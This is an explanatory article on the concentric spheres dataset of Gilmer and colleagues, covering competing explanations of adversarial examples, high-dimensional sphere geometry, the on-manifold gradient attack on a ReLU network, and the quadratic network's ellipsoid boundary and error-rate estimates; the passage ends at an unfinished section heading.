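# The concentric spheres dataset and adversarial examples in high dimensions

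## The task and the two quantities it measures

The concentric spheres dataset is an artificial classification problem in which each data point lies on one of two spheres with a common centre, and a classifier has to tell which one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) to study adversarial examples, a type of error in image classifiers whose cause was in dispute. In their main experiment, which used 500 dimensions, they trained a neural network that made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a deliberate search still found misclassified points close to typical ones. They also proved that any classifier that errs on a small fixed share of a high-dimensional sphere must have errors close to most points on that sphere.

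Gilmer and six colleagues at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, released the paper in January 2018 and presented it that year in the workshop track of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In September 2018 they released a revision under a new title, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*.

### Adversarial examples and the explanations of early 2018

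An adversarial example is a misclassified input, found by deliberate search, that lies close to a correctly classified one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started with photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to people, but AlexNet labelled every published example an ostrich.

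Random changes to an image do far less harm than changes found by search. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Changes found by search reduced accuracy to zero with roughly a sixteenth of the amplitude. Yet the networks did well on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors might be extremely rare but spread so finely, like the rational numbers among the reals, that one lies near virtually every test image. They did not measure how rare the errors were.

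By 2016 the most widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples was that networks are too linear. Goodfellow, who later co-wrote the spheres paper, proposed this with Shlens and Szegedy in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x, a weighted sum of its n inputs, and no single input may change by more than ε. The score increases most when each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This adds εmn to the score, where m is the average size of a weight, so the change to the score grows with n even though the change to each input stays tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack. With pixel changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier of MNIST digits to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

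When a linear attack succeeds on a deep network, it shows that the network is close enough to linear for the attack to work. It is weaker evidence that linearity is the underlying cause of adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputed the linear explanation and proposed that the boundary a network learns is close to the data but tilted relative to them, so a short step in the right direction crosses it.

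A second group of researchers proposed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays that natural images occupy, in places where a network has had no training. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *PixelDefend* using PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable an image is. Adversarial changes of about 3% per pixel, barely visible to people, systematically lowered the estimated probability of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Moving the altered images back towards more probable ones before classification raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%. But they also found that random noise pushes images off the training distribution without reducing accuracy comparably, so leaving the manifold cannot be enough to cause an error.

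Other researchers attributed adversarial examples to the network's architecture. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) used a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. They showed that an attack of size ε can raise the average loss by at most ε times this constant times another constant determined by the loss function. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a deep network can in principle magnify a small change enormously. For eight layers of AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues had computed upper bounds between 2.75 and 11, whose product is nearly 800,000. They warned that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one would rule them out. Cisse and colleagues trained networks that keep each layer's constant near or below 1 and found them more robust than ordinary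 networks.

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) replaced the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the standard unit that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, with units that raise positive inputs to a high power. A model using the thirtieth power correctly classified 97% of the adversarial digits built to fool models with low powers. When Krotov and Hopfield attacked the high-power model directly, they could still change its answer, but the altered images looked like blends of two digits, which a person might also misread.

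These accounts have different remedies, and by 2018 researchers had tried several without solving the problem. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a 2020 survey of the field, still found no universally accepted hypothesis.

### The geometric hypothesis and the dataset built to test it

Gilmer and colleagues proposed that high-dimensional geometry and a small error rate are enough to produce adversarial examples. In a space with many dimensions, a region that holds a tiny share of the data can be close to nearly all the rest. A classifier that makes only a few errors could therefore have one near almost every input, even if its units and weights have no special defect and the errors lie on the data manifold. If so, explaining adversarial examples would require explaining why the classifier makes any errors at all.

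The hypothesis is compatible with the linear one. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) presents them as explanations that may both hold. Under the linear hypothesis, the sum εmn also grows with the dimension, so finding more adversarial examples in higher dimensions would not favour either explanation. Errors that lie exactly on the data manifold would be more telling, as would finding that networks of very different design but equal error rates have errors at about the same distance from a typical data point.

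Either point is hard to check with image data. The exact probability of a photograph is unknown, so Song and colleagues had to rely on a second network's estimate. There is also no known perfect classifier to compare a trained one with. Gilmer and colleagues therefore created a synthetic dataset for which both the probability distribution and the perfect classifier are known.

Each data point x is a list of n numbers, and its distance from the origin is either 1 or R, with equal probability. The two classes are the inner sphere, at distance 1, and the outer sphere, at distance R. The original experiment used R = 1.3. To draw a random point on the inner sphere, one draws a vector z of n independent standard normal numbers and divides it by its length. Multiplying the result by R gives a random point on the outer sphere. Every direction is equally likely because the probability density of z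 depends only on its length.

Gilmer and colleagues list the advantages of this synthetic dataset. The density of the data is known and is uniform over each sphere. A perfect classifier exists, which labels a point "outer" if its distance from the origin exceeds 1.15. This boundary is a sphere of radius (R + 1)/2, and it leaves a margin of 0.15 on both sides. One can design a network that provably can represent a perfect boundary, so a failure to learn one is not necessarily a failure of capacity. The experimenter can also make the task harder or easier by changing n and R. Errors are easy to verify because a point that moves but stays on its own sphere keeps its true label, whereas with images a person has to judge whether the altered input still belongs to its class.

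The rule is simple but somewhat hard to learn. For n = 500, a single coordinate typically has a size of about 0.045 on the inner sphere and 0.058 on the outer, so one coordinate is almost useless for predicting the class. Even the best linear classifier, which divides the space with one flat cut, is right only about 53% of the time. The classes differ in the sum of all the squared coordinates, which is 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer, and a network has to learn to approximate that sum.

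The authors call their choice of R = 1.3 "a bit arbitrary", and they did not explore in detail how the gap between the spheres affects the errors. They also confined the data to two thin shells for simplicity. They trained some networks on new random points at every step and others on a fixed set of N points used repeatedly.

### Error rate and average distance to an error

Three definitions turn the puzzle about image classifiers into something measurable on the spheres. The error set E of a model is the set of all points of the data distribution that the model misclassifies. The error rate μ(E) is the probability that a random data point falls in E. The average distance to an error is

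d(E) = the mean, over random data points x, of the distance from x to the nearest point of E.

The distance is Euclidean, and it is zero for a point that is itself misclassified. Gilmer and colleagues state their theorem and report both quantities for the inner sphere, so in their results E is the set of misclassified points on that sphere and μ(E) is the fraction of the sphere that E covers.

Random sampling can estimate μ(E) only if errors are common enough to appear in the sample. If a model makes no errors on 10 million random points, the sample puts an upper limit on the error rate but cannot distinguish a rate of one in a billion from zero. Estimating d(E) requires starting from random points and searching for the closest error to each. The search may find an error that is not the closest and overstate the distance, so reported values of d(E) for trained networks are best read as estimates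 that tend to be too high.

The puzzle is that μ(E) and d(E) are both small, so most inputs are classified correctly but also have an error nearby. This can happen even in two dimensions. If errors cover 1% of a circle of radius 1 and form a single arc, the average distance to an error is about 1.25, more than half the diameter. If the same 1% is split into a thousand evenly spaced slivers, the average distance falls below 0.002. On a circle, then, rare errors are close to most points only if they are finely scattered, which is essentially what Szegedy and colleagues had guessed about images. In 500 dimensions, errors don't need to be scattered, because a single compact region of them is already close to most of the sphere.

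### What a sphere is like in 500 dimensions

Three facts about high-dimensional spheres account for this. The squares of the coordinates of a random point x on the unit sphere in n dimensions add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/n on average. Each coordinate is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1/n, because it is a standard normal number divided by the length of z, which hardly varies when n is large. At n = 500, that length is about 22.4, give or take 3%, and the standard deviation of a coordinate is 1/√500, or about 0.045. The normal approximation improves as n grows, and Gilmer and colleagues use it in the proof of their theorem. By symmetry, the same holds for the position of x along any fixed direction, not just the axes.

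It follows that most of the sphere lies near its equator. If we call any direction north, a point's height above or below the equator is its coordinate in that direction. For n = 500, about 95% of the sphere lies within 0.088 of the equator, although the poles are at height 1. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a band that narrow holds less than 9% of the surface. This concentration occurs whichever direction we call north, so a typical point is close to almost any equator chosen beforehand, and the points do not crowd into one particular belt.

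Two random points of the unit sphere lie about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The squared distance between x and y is 2 − 2x·y, and x·y is the position of y along the direction of x, which by the first fact is nearly always close to 0. At n = 500, about 95% of pairs are between 1.35 and 1.47 apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), which uses the same dataset, notes that the median distance on a sphere of radius r is exactly r√2, so for the outer sphere it is about 1.84. Even among 10,000 random points of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, which form about 50 million pairs, the closest pair can be expected to lie more than 1.2 apart. The outer sphere is only 0.3 away from any point of the inner sphere. Random training data therefore contain almost no points near any given point.

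For the network that made no mistakes on random points, the average distance to the nearest error found on the sphere was 0.18, about an eighth of the distance between two random points. A random step of that length is still unlikely to reach such an error, because it typically moves a point by only about 0.008 along any one direction chosen beforehand. The rest of the step goes into the other 499 dimensions. A search that follows the network's gradient can take the whole step in the direction that leads to an error.

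## Finding errors in a ReLU network that makes none on 20 million samples

Gilmer and colleagues search for errors with what they call a manifold attack, a form of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD alternates between taking a step along the gradient and returning to a set of allowed points. In attacks on image classifiers, this set is usually every image within a small distance ε of the starting image. In the manifold attack, it is the whole sphere on which the search starts.

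### How the manifold attack works

Take a random point of the inner sphere that the network classifies correctly. The network's output is the probability that the point belongs to the outer sphere, and the loss at that point grows as this probability rises. The attack repeats three steps, up to 1,000 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the point's 500 coordinates, keeping the network's weights fixed.
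2. Move the point a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Divide the new point by its length, which returns it to the inner sphere.

If the search starts on the outer sphere, the third step also multiplies the point by R. Training, by contrast, keeps the data fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss.

The third step rescales the point to keep it on its original sphere. Without rescaling, the simplest way to make an inner point look like an outer one would be to lengthen it, since a network that has learned the task should respond strongly to length. But a point lengthened from 1 to 1.3 is on the outer sphere, so classifying it as outer would be correct. Rescaling cancels the outward part of each step, so only movement along the sphere accumulates.

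The manifold attack keeps the point on its own sphere, so its true label and probability density cannot change. Any misclassified point the attack reaches is therefore a real error, and is as likely under the data distribution as the starting point. An optimal classifier is right everywhere on both spheres, so the attack would fail from every starting point. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) is therefore mistaken in describing the spheres as a case in which adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier.

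To estimate the distance to an error, Gilmer and colleagues stopped the attack at the first misclassified point and measured how far it was from the starting point. To find the worst errors, they let the attack run until the loss stopped rising, however far it moved along the sphere.

A distance measured with the first rule is an upper bound on the true distance to the nearest error, because the gradient gives only the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the current point, and following it can miss a nearer error. The same holds for searches on image networks, where Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, treat the distances they find as upper bounds.

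### The 500-dimensional experiment

The network in the main experiment had 500 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs each and one output, with about 1.5 million weights in total. Both hidden layers used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and spread over the current batch. Gilmer and colleagues trained the network for 1 million steps with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every step used 50 new random points, so the network saw 50 million points and had no fixed training set to memorise. Even with that many points, a new random point on the inner sphere is typically more than 1.2 away from the nearest training point on that sphere.

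Gilmer and colleagues then tested the network on 10 million new random points from each sphere, and it classified all 20 million correctly. They describe its error rate as less than 1 in 10 million, a slightly stronger claim than the test supports. A network with exactly that error rate on the inner sphere would still make no mistakes on 10 million random points about 37% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test shows only that the error rate μ(E) is below about 3 in 10 million on each sphere.

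The manifold attack nevertheless found errors. The nearest error it found was, on average, 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. Individual distances were tightly concentrated around this mean, so there was no large group of points without an error nearby. High-dimensional geometry makes this uniformity likely. Moving a point changes its distance to the nearest error by at most the length of the move, and any quantity with this property has a standard deviation of at most about 0.045 on a sphere in 500 dimensions.

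Twenty million random points can miss errors that lie so close to them because random steps of length 0.18 hardly ever reach such errors, and longer steps help surprisingly little. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyses a related model, in which the two classes lie around separate centres. In that model, the probability that a random perturbation changes the classifier's answer falls towards zero as the dimension grows. In the experiments this held even for perturbations 50 times as long as the distance between the centres, while a gradient-based attack easily found a perturbation that changed the answer. Random testing, with new data points or with noise added to old ones, is therefore weak evidence about what a directed search will find.

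### Three slices through the input space

Gilmer and colleagues plotted the network's predictions on three two-dimensional slices through the 500-dimensional space to see the boundary near the errors. Each slice passes through the origin and contains two chosen perpendicular directions. The two spheres appear as circles of radius 1 and 1.3, and the ideal boundary as a circle of radius 1.15.

The first slice uses two random directions. The network's boundary on this slice is close to the ideal circle, although the network was trained on no points between the spheres. This is encouraging but adds little to the random test, because every point where a random slice meets one of the spheres is a random point on that sphere. The plot therefore amounts to a few more random samples.

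The second slice replaces one of the random directions with the direction of a worst-case error. The boundary in this slice is badly distorted, and it bulges so far outwards along the adversarial direction that the network confidently assigns points more than 2 units from the origin to the inner sphere.

The third slice contains the directions of two different worst-case errors. The network misclassifies the entire circle where this slice meets the outer sphere, although the two searches guaranteed errors in only two directions.

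The network can misclassify a whole circle of points on the outer sphere and still make no errors on 10 million random points of that sphere, because almost no random point comes near the slice containing the circle. On average, a given two-dimensional slice accounts for 2/500, or 0.4%, of a random point's squared length. The probability that it accounts for more than a share t is exactly (1 − t)²⁴⁹, which is about 4 in a trillion for t = 0.1. A point on the circle has a share of 1. The errors must extend some way beyond the slice, since the attack reaches errors from typical points, but they can still occupy a tiny part of the sphere.

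Paiton and colleagues found a similar contrast in networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Starting from a test image, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The boundary was considerably more curved within the subspaces spanned by these directions than within random subspaces. It also usually stayed close to the image in directions between the ones they had searched, much as the errors on the third slice fill the gap between two worst cases. Their searches ran over all pixel values and could leave the data manifold, so the similarity is in the shape of the boundary, not in where the errors lie.

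### How small a distance of 0.18 is

A move of 0.18 is small compared with the distances between data points. Gilmer and colleagues report that even the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was about 1.25 apart. Moving a point by 0.18 changes its direction from the centre of the sphere by only about 10 degrees.

The average distance to an error is less impressive when compared with the gap between the classes. It is slightly more than the distance to the ideal boundary, which is 0.15, and a little more than half the distance to the outer sphere. The well-known adversarial changes to images were too slight for people to see. Human perception can't serve as a standard here because humans cannot solve the spheres task in high dimensions at all, as Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable*.

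However, the comparison with the gap is not quite fair to the geometric hypothesis. A step of 0.15 outwards reaches the point where the label ought to change, but a move along the sphere never changes the correct label. A perfect classifier would therefore still be right after a move of any length along the sphere, up to the diameter of 2. For this network, the nearest error found was 0.18 away on average, and the true distance is smaller if the search missed nearer errors. How far this falls short of the largest achievable distance depends on the network's error rate, which the random test could not measure.

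### Errors at different dimensions

If high dimension causes these errors, they should disappear in low dimensions. To check this, Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on spheres of various dimensions and attacked each network. The manifold attack found no errors below n = 100. The average distance to an error settled near 0.7 at n = 100 and near 0.18 at n = 500.

The average distance falls as the dimension grows, as predicted, but it falls faster than a simple scaling would suggest. The spread of a sphere along any one direction is 1/√n. If that were the only change, going from 100 to 500 dimensions would reduce an average distance of 0.7 to about 0.31. The measured distance is 0.18, probably because the networks also make more errors at n = 500, where the task is harder. The sweep therefore cannot by itself separate the effect of the sphere's geometry from the effect of the classifier's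 quality.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found a similar problem with images. They shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of pixels but keeps the content much the same. Adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution rose, across a range of network designs. They leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry combined with the data distribution, or the network architecture.

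The other end of the sweep needs even more care, because a failed attack does not prove that no error exists. In two dimensions, checking a dense grid of points can almost settle the question. Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 100 points from two circles, evaluated it on a dense grid covering the plane, and found no apparent errors on either circle. Such a grid is impossible at n = 90, so all the evidence there comes from a search that might have stopped at a local peak of the loss, or needed more steps or different starting points.

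A search can also fail for purely numerical reasons. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) describes this problem for a simple classifier that uses the squares of the 500 coordinates. The classifier computes a score and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out towards 0 and 1. At a score of 20 the sigmoid's slope is only about 2 in a billion, and a computer may round the resulting gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if there are many errors. Bekasov and Murray avoided this by maximising the score itself, which increases with the probability but does not flatten out.

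Their paper also gives a different threshold for the sweep. They write that the attack succeeds above 60 dimensions, citing Gilmer and colleagues. The citation is accurate for a version from before the September 2018 revision, in which about 60 was the highest dimension at which Gilmer and colleagues had trained a ReLU network with no errors that they could find. The revised figure is 100. Both figures depend on the particular networks and the particular search for errors, and neither marks a sudden change in the geometry of the sphere.

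### Errors on and off the data manifold

The experiment refutes the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the data manifold. Every error the manifold attack found is exactly as far from the origin as the data are, and has the same probability density as the points the network classifies correctly. Several defences of the time, including *PixelDefend*, moved inputs back towards the manifold before classifying them. Such a defence would not move these errors, because they are already on the manifold. One genuine error on the sphere is enough to disprove the claim, so the conclusion does not depend on how good the search was.

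The adversarial examples of image classifiers may not lie on the data manifold. Kindermans and Staats tested this with Squiggles, a dataset of small computer-drawn images of curves. The task is to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A known procedure generates each curve from a list of numbers, so an attack that changes only those numbers always produces another legitimate image, and a program can recompute its true label. They trained a ResNet-34, a common image-recognition network, on 66 million such images, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. An attack that changed the pixels by amounts people find very hard to notice reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The most effective attack that stayed on the manifold reduced accuracy only to 94.8%, and many of the images it produced looked ambiguous to people as well.

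So the off-manifold explanation accounts for most adversarial examples on that dataset. Kindermans and Staats add that Stutz and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result with data from another known generator. The explanation is also still used for larger models. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, move its internal representations of images in directions in which those of ordinary images rarely vary. This evidence is less direct than that from Squiggles, because the manifold of ordinary images has to be estimated from samples.

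The spheres are an unusually favourable place to look for errors on the manifold. At any point of a sphere in 500 dimensions, 499 independent directions run along the sphere and only one leads off it. For natural images, most directions probably lead off the manifold. *Distance Learner* (Chetan and Kwatra, 2022) cites estimates that popular image datasets have fewer than 50 intrinsic dimensions, and adapts the spheres dataset to match. It keeps the radii of 1 and 1.3 but places 50-dimensional spheres in a 500-dimensional space, so that most directions lead off the data. The standard classifier in that paper also made no errors on random test points, and PGD again found adversarial examples. But the search could leave the spheres, so the result does not show whether any of the errors lie on them. In the sweep by Gilmer and colleagues, the attack had to stay on the sphere and found no errors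 on spheres of about 50 dimensions.

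## The quadratic network, whose errors can be calculated

The ReLU network's error rate was too small to measure, and its boundary has no simple formula that would show where the errors are. Gilmer and colleagues therefore trained a simpler model, the quadratic network, on the same spheres. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, and the lengths of its axes show whether the model makes any errors.

### From the network to an ellipsoid

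The quadratic network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the n inputs and squares it. The output unit adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a number b. The score of a point x is therefore

score(x) = w·|Wx|² + b,

where W is the matrix of hidden weights, with one row for each hidden unit. A positive score means "outer". With 500 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the network has 500,002 adjustable numbers. The design suits the task, because a network that treats all directions equally computes a multiple of the squared distance from the origin.

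Singular value decomposition simplifies the score. Any matrix W is a product USVᵀ, in which Vᵀ rotates the input space, S stretches it along the coordinate axes by factors s₁, s₂ and so on, and U rotates the result (either rotation may include a reflection). The last rotation does not change any lengths, so |Wx|² depends only on the first two steps. If z stands for the rotated input Vᵀx, then

score(x) = w·Σ sᵢ²zᵢ² + b.

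The boundary is where the score is zero. In a network that labels the origin "inner", b is negative, and dividing by −b gives

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, with αᵢ = w·sᵢ²/(−b).

This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with half-axes of length 1/√αᵢ. By symmetry, a random data point has the same distribution in the new coordinates as in the old ones.

The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/R² (about 0.59) and 1, which means the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres. On the inner sphere the zᵢ² add up to 1, so Σ αᵢzᵢ² is an average of the coefficients, weighted by the zᵢ². If no coefficient exceeds 1, this average can't exceed 1 either, and the network classifies the whole inner sphere correctly. If some αᵢ exceeds 1, the network misclassifies the point at distance 1 along axis i, where the sum equals αᵢ. On the outer sphere the zᵢ² add up to R², and the same argument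 gives the lower limit.

Random tests miss these errors because a random point gives each coefficient a weight of about 1/500. Its weighted average is therefore close to the plain mean of all 500, so random points test little more than that mean. A search can find points that put more weight on the coefficients that are wrong.

The manifold attack makes this shift. From a point on the inner sphere, each step along the gradient of the score enlarges every zᵢ by a percentage proportional to αᵢ, and rescaling then restores the point's length. After many steps, the coordinate with the largest coefficient has outgrown the others, and the point is close to the worst error on the sphere. The score has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck, so failing to find an error in this network would be good evidence that there are none, unless numerical problems such as a vanishing gradient stopped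 the search.

The ellipsoid depends on n(n + 1)/2 numbers, or 125,250 for n = 500, which is far fewer than the network has weights. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study how many labels an attacker needs to do at least half as well as the best possible attack, if the attacker cannot see the weights and can only ask for the labels of chosen points. They expect on the order of n² labels to be enough for the quadratic network, since that many numbers describe the boundary. They also proved that on the order of n labels are necessary in a simplified model, where the errors form a single randomly oriented region cut off by a plane. They write that half of all points are within about 0.18 of an error in the quadratic network, but Gilmer and colleagues reported that distance for the ReLU network.

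### Unlimited data and a million examples

The quadratic network learned a perfect boundary when it had 1,000 hidden units and trained on new random points at every step. All 500 coefficients ended inside the allowed range, which rules out errors on either sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained the same network on a fixed set of one million points. It again made no errors on 10 million new random points from each sphere, but this time most of its coefficients were outside the range, and each such coefficient guarantees errors on one of the spheres. The text of the revised paper gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate near 10⁻²⁰, while the histogram's caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The main text of an earlier version has the caption's figures, so the caption probably describes an earlier run. The caption in that version also gives the training set as 100,000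 points, but the text gives one million.

A million examples are not enough to determine 125,250 numbers when each example comes with only a class label, which indicates whether Σ αᵢzᵢ² should be above or below 1. The labels give a million inequalities, and a wide range of ellipsoids satisfies them all. Bayesian methods, which Bekasov and Murray applied to a similar model, average over such a range instead of choosing one ellipsoid from it. A million examples would be more than enough if each came with the exact value of the sum. *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019) proves that n(n + 1)/2 random examples are necessary and sufficient to determine the function in that case, where the network learns to reproduce the outputs of another quadratic network.

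The inequalities also constrain any single coefficient only weakly. Among half a million random points on the inner sphere, even the point furthest along a given axis typically gives that axis less than 5% of the total weight. If the other coefficients are near 0.76, the value for a perfectly placed boundary, the remaining one would have to exceed 5 before the network misclassified that point, even though the correct upper limit is 1. The coefficient could also fall to zero without causing an error on any training point from the outer sphere.

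### How training moves away from a perfect solution

The wrong coefficients might only mean that training had failed to find a perfect solution. To check this, Gilmer and colleagues set the quadratic network's weights to a perfect solution, with every coefficient in the allowed range, and then trained it further. Before this training, the network gave points on the inner sphere a probability of 0.0016 of being on the outer sphere, and points on the outer sphere a probability of 0.9994. If all the coefficients were equal, these probabilities imply that each coefficient was about 0.76 and that the boundary was a sphere with the ideal radius of 1.15.

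Training lowered this network's average loss on test points, but its worst-case loss rose rapidly, and so did the number of wrong coefficients. After 1,000 steps, a search could find adversarial examples again.

The network could drift away from a perfect boundary because its training objective, cross-entropy, does not measure accuracy. The cross-entropy loss of an example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss approaches zero as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero. Its slope with respect to the score has size 1 − p, so at the perfect start it was 0.0016 for inner points and 0.0006 for outer ones. Because these slopes are not zero, training continues to change the weights even when the network makes no errors. The easiest way to reduce the loss further is to make the scores of typical points more extreme. These scores depend on the mean of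 the coefficients, so the average loss hardly changes if the individual coefficients spread out around that mean.

Two features of the training procedure probably explain why they spread so soon. Each step used 50 points, which span at most 50 of the 500 dimensions, so a single update affects different directions very unequally. Adam also divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so tiny gradients can still produce steps of ordinary length. Reusing training points cannot have caused the first errors, because 1,000 steps use at most 50,000 of the million points.

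Reusing points does matter later in training. When every step uses new points, the random imbalances in each batch tend to cancel over a long run, but the imbalances in a fixed set remain. In half a million random points from the inner sphere, the average squared length is about 6% too high along some directions and about 6% too low along others. The network can reduce its training loss by fitting these imbalances, which plausibly explains why only the run with unlimited data ended in a perfect model.

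Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, found another way in which cross-entropy can lead to a badly placed boundary. They studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on data that lie in a flat subspace of few dimensions, and proved that the boundary can separate the classes but end up much closer to the training points than necessary. Their theorem does not apply to the concentric spheres, where the data fill all the dimensions, but in both cases the loss can fall while the boundary lies close to the data.

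### Estimating the error rate from the coefficients

The coefficients determine the error rate exactly, but computing it takes some work. Gilmer and colleagues estimate it with the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal if no few terms dominate. A point of the inner sphere is an error if Σ αᵢzᵢ² > 1. The zᵢ are not independent, but each is a standard normal number uᵢ divided by the length |u|, and the uᵢ are independent. Multiplying the condition by |u|² = Σ uᵢ² and moving everything to one side gives

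Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0.

This step is exact. Ahmed, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Quadratic Forms in Gaussian Random Variables Theoretical Results and Applications*, describe it as the general link between ratios of quadratic expressions and single expressions that can be positive or negative. The approximation comes next. The terms are now independent, and each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has

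mean M = Σ (αᵢ − 1) and variance S² = 2·Σ (αᵢ − 1)².

If the sum is approximately normal, the probability that it is positive is

μ(E) ≈ Φ(M/S).

In an accurate model, M is negative and much larger in magnitude than S, so the estimate is tiny. For the outer sphere, we replace 1 with 1/R² in both sums and calculate the probability that the result is negative.

This is the version in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text omits the square root from its definition of the standard deviation and reverses a sign at the end. These mistakes are easy to notice in practice because they make an excellent model appear to be wrong most of the time.

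By this estimate, many ellipsoids far from a sphere are almost free of errors. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the mean coefficient must be near (1 + 1/R²)/2, or about 0.80, and the variance must not be too high. The tolerance for wrong coefficients grows with the dimension. If the same pattern of coefficients is repeated over more dimensions, M grows in proportion to n but S only in proportion to √n, so M/S grows and the estimated error rate falls.

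### A model with every coefficient wrong

In an example with n = 500, half the coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1. All of them are outside the range from 0.59 to 1, but their mean is 0.80, which is almost ideal. Then M = 250 × (−0.5) + 250 × 0.1 = −100 and S² = 2 × (250 × 0.25 + 250 × 0.01) = 130, so S is about 11.4. The ratio M/S is about −8.8, and the estimated error rate on the inner sphere is about 10⁻¹⁸. Using the main text's formula without correcting its slips would give 78%.

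The error rate in this example can also be calculated exactly. Let B be the share of a point's squared length that falls on the 250 coordinates with coefficient 1.1. The weighted average of the coefficients is 0.5 + 0.6B, so the network misclassifies an inner point when B exceeds 5/6. For a random point, B follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 125, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. The probability that B exceeds 5/6 is about 5 × 10⁻³⁴, and the probability of an error on the outer sphere is about 7 × 10⁻³⁸, so random testing has practically no chance of finding an error on either sphere.

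A search would find these errors easily. A typical inner point has B close to 0.5. Enlarging the 250 coordinates with coefficient 1.1 by 29% and shrinking the other 250 by 42% takes it to the nearest error. The point stays on the inner sphere and moves by about 0.36, somewhat less than the largest distance the sphere's geometry allows at this error rate. A typical coordinate changes by less than 0.02.

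The error rate depends heavily on the dimension. In 50 dimensions, a model with the same two coefficients would misclassify about 1 in 14,000 random points on the inner sphere, and a modest test set would reveal the problem.

The central-limit estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is too high by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The normal approximation is good near the middle of the distribution but need not be accurate nearly nine standard deviations out. In this example the actual upper tail is much thinner than a normal one because the larger terms are negative, and they can lower the sum without limit but can raise it only by shrinking to zero.

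The estimate can also be far too low, which is more dangerous. Suppose 499 coefficients are 0.75 and one is 5. M/S is then about −12.4, and the estimated error rate on the inner sphere is about 10⁻³⁵. The exact rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, because a point is misclassified if more than 5.9% of its squared length lies along the one bad axis. One term dominates the tail, so the normal approximation fails. This model would have about a two in three chance of making no errors on 10 million random inner points, and a typical inner point would be about 0.2 from the nearest error. Both figures are close to the ReLU network's results, though that network's errors may not come from a single bad direction.

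Gilmer and colleagues note that they apply the theorem in the tail, where its accuracy is unclear. They report that its estimates matched the observed error rate wherever 10 million random points contained enough errors to measure. They also tried to prove a strict upper bound with concentration inequalities, but the bounds were too weak to be useful. Their figures of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ are therefore not reliable even as orders of magnitude. The findings that most coefficients were wrong and that the random test produced no errors do not depend on these figures.

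Better calculations are possible because Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is a weighted sum of independent squared normal numbers, which statisticians have studied in detail. *New methods to compute the generalized chi-square distribution* (Das, 2024) compares several ways to compute its probabilities and provides software for them. For this problem, an older method due to Imhof is more promising than the paper's ray-tracing method, because it computes the probability from an integral and does not need to sample any errors. Das provides a slow version of it with extra numerical precision for the tails. Ray-tracing sends rays from the origin in all directions and adds up the probability along each. It can compute values near 10⁻³⁰⁸, but it would not help here because the sign of Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² depends only on the direction of u, so each ray lies wholly inside or wholly outside the error region. In 500 dimensions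 the software picks the rays at random, which amounts to testing random points.

### Accuracy while ignoring most of the input

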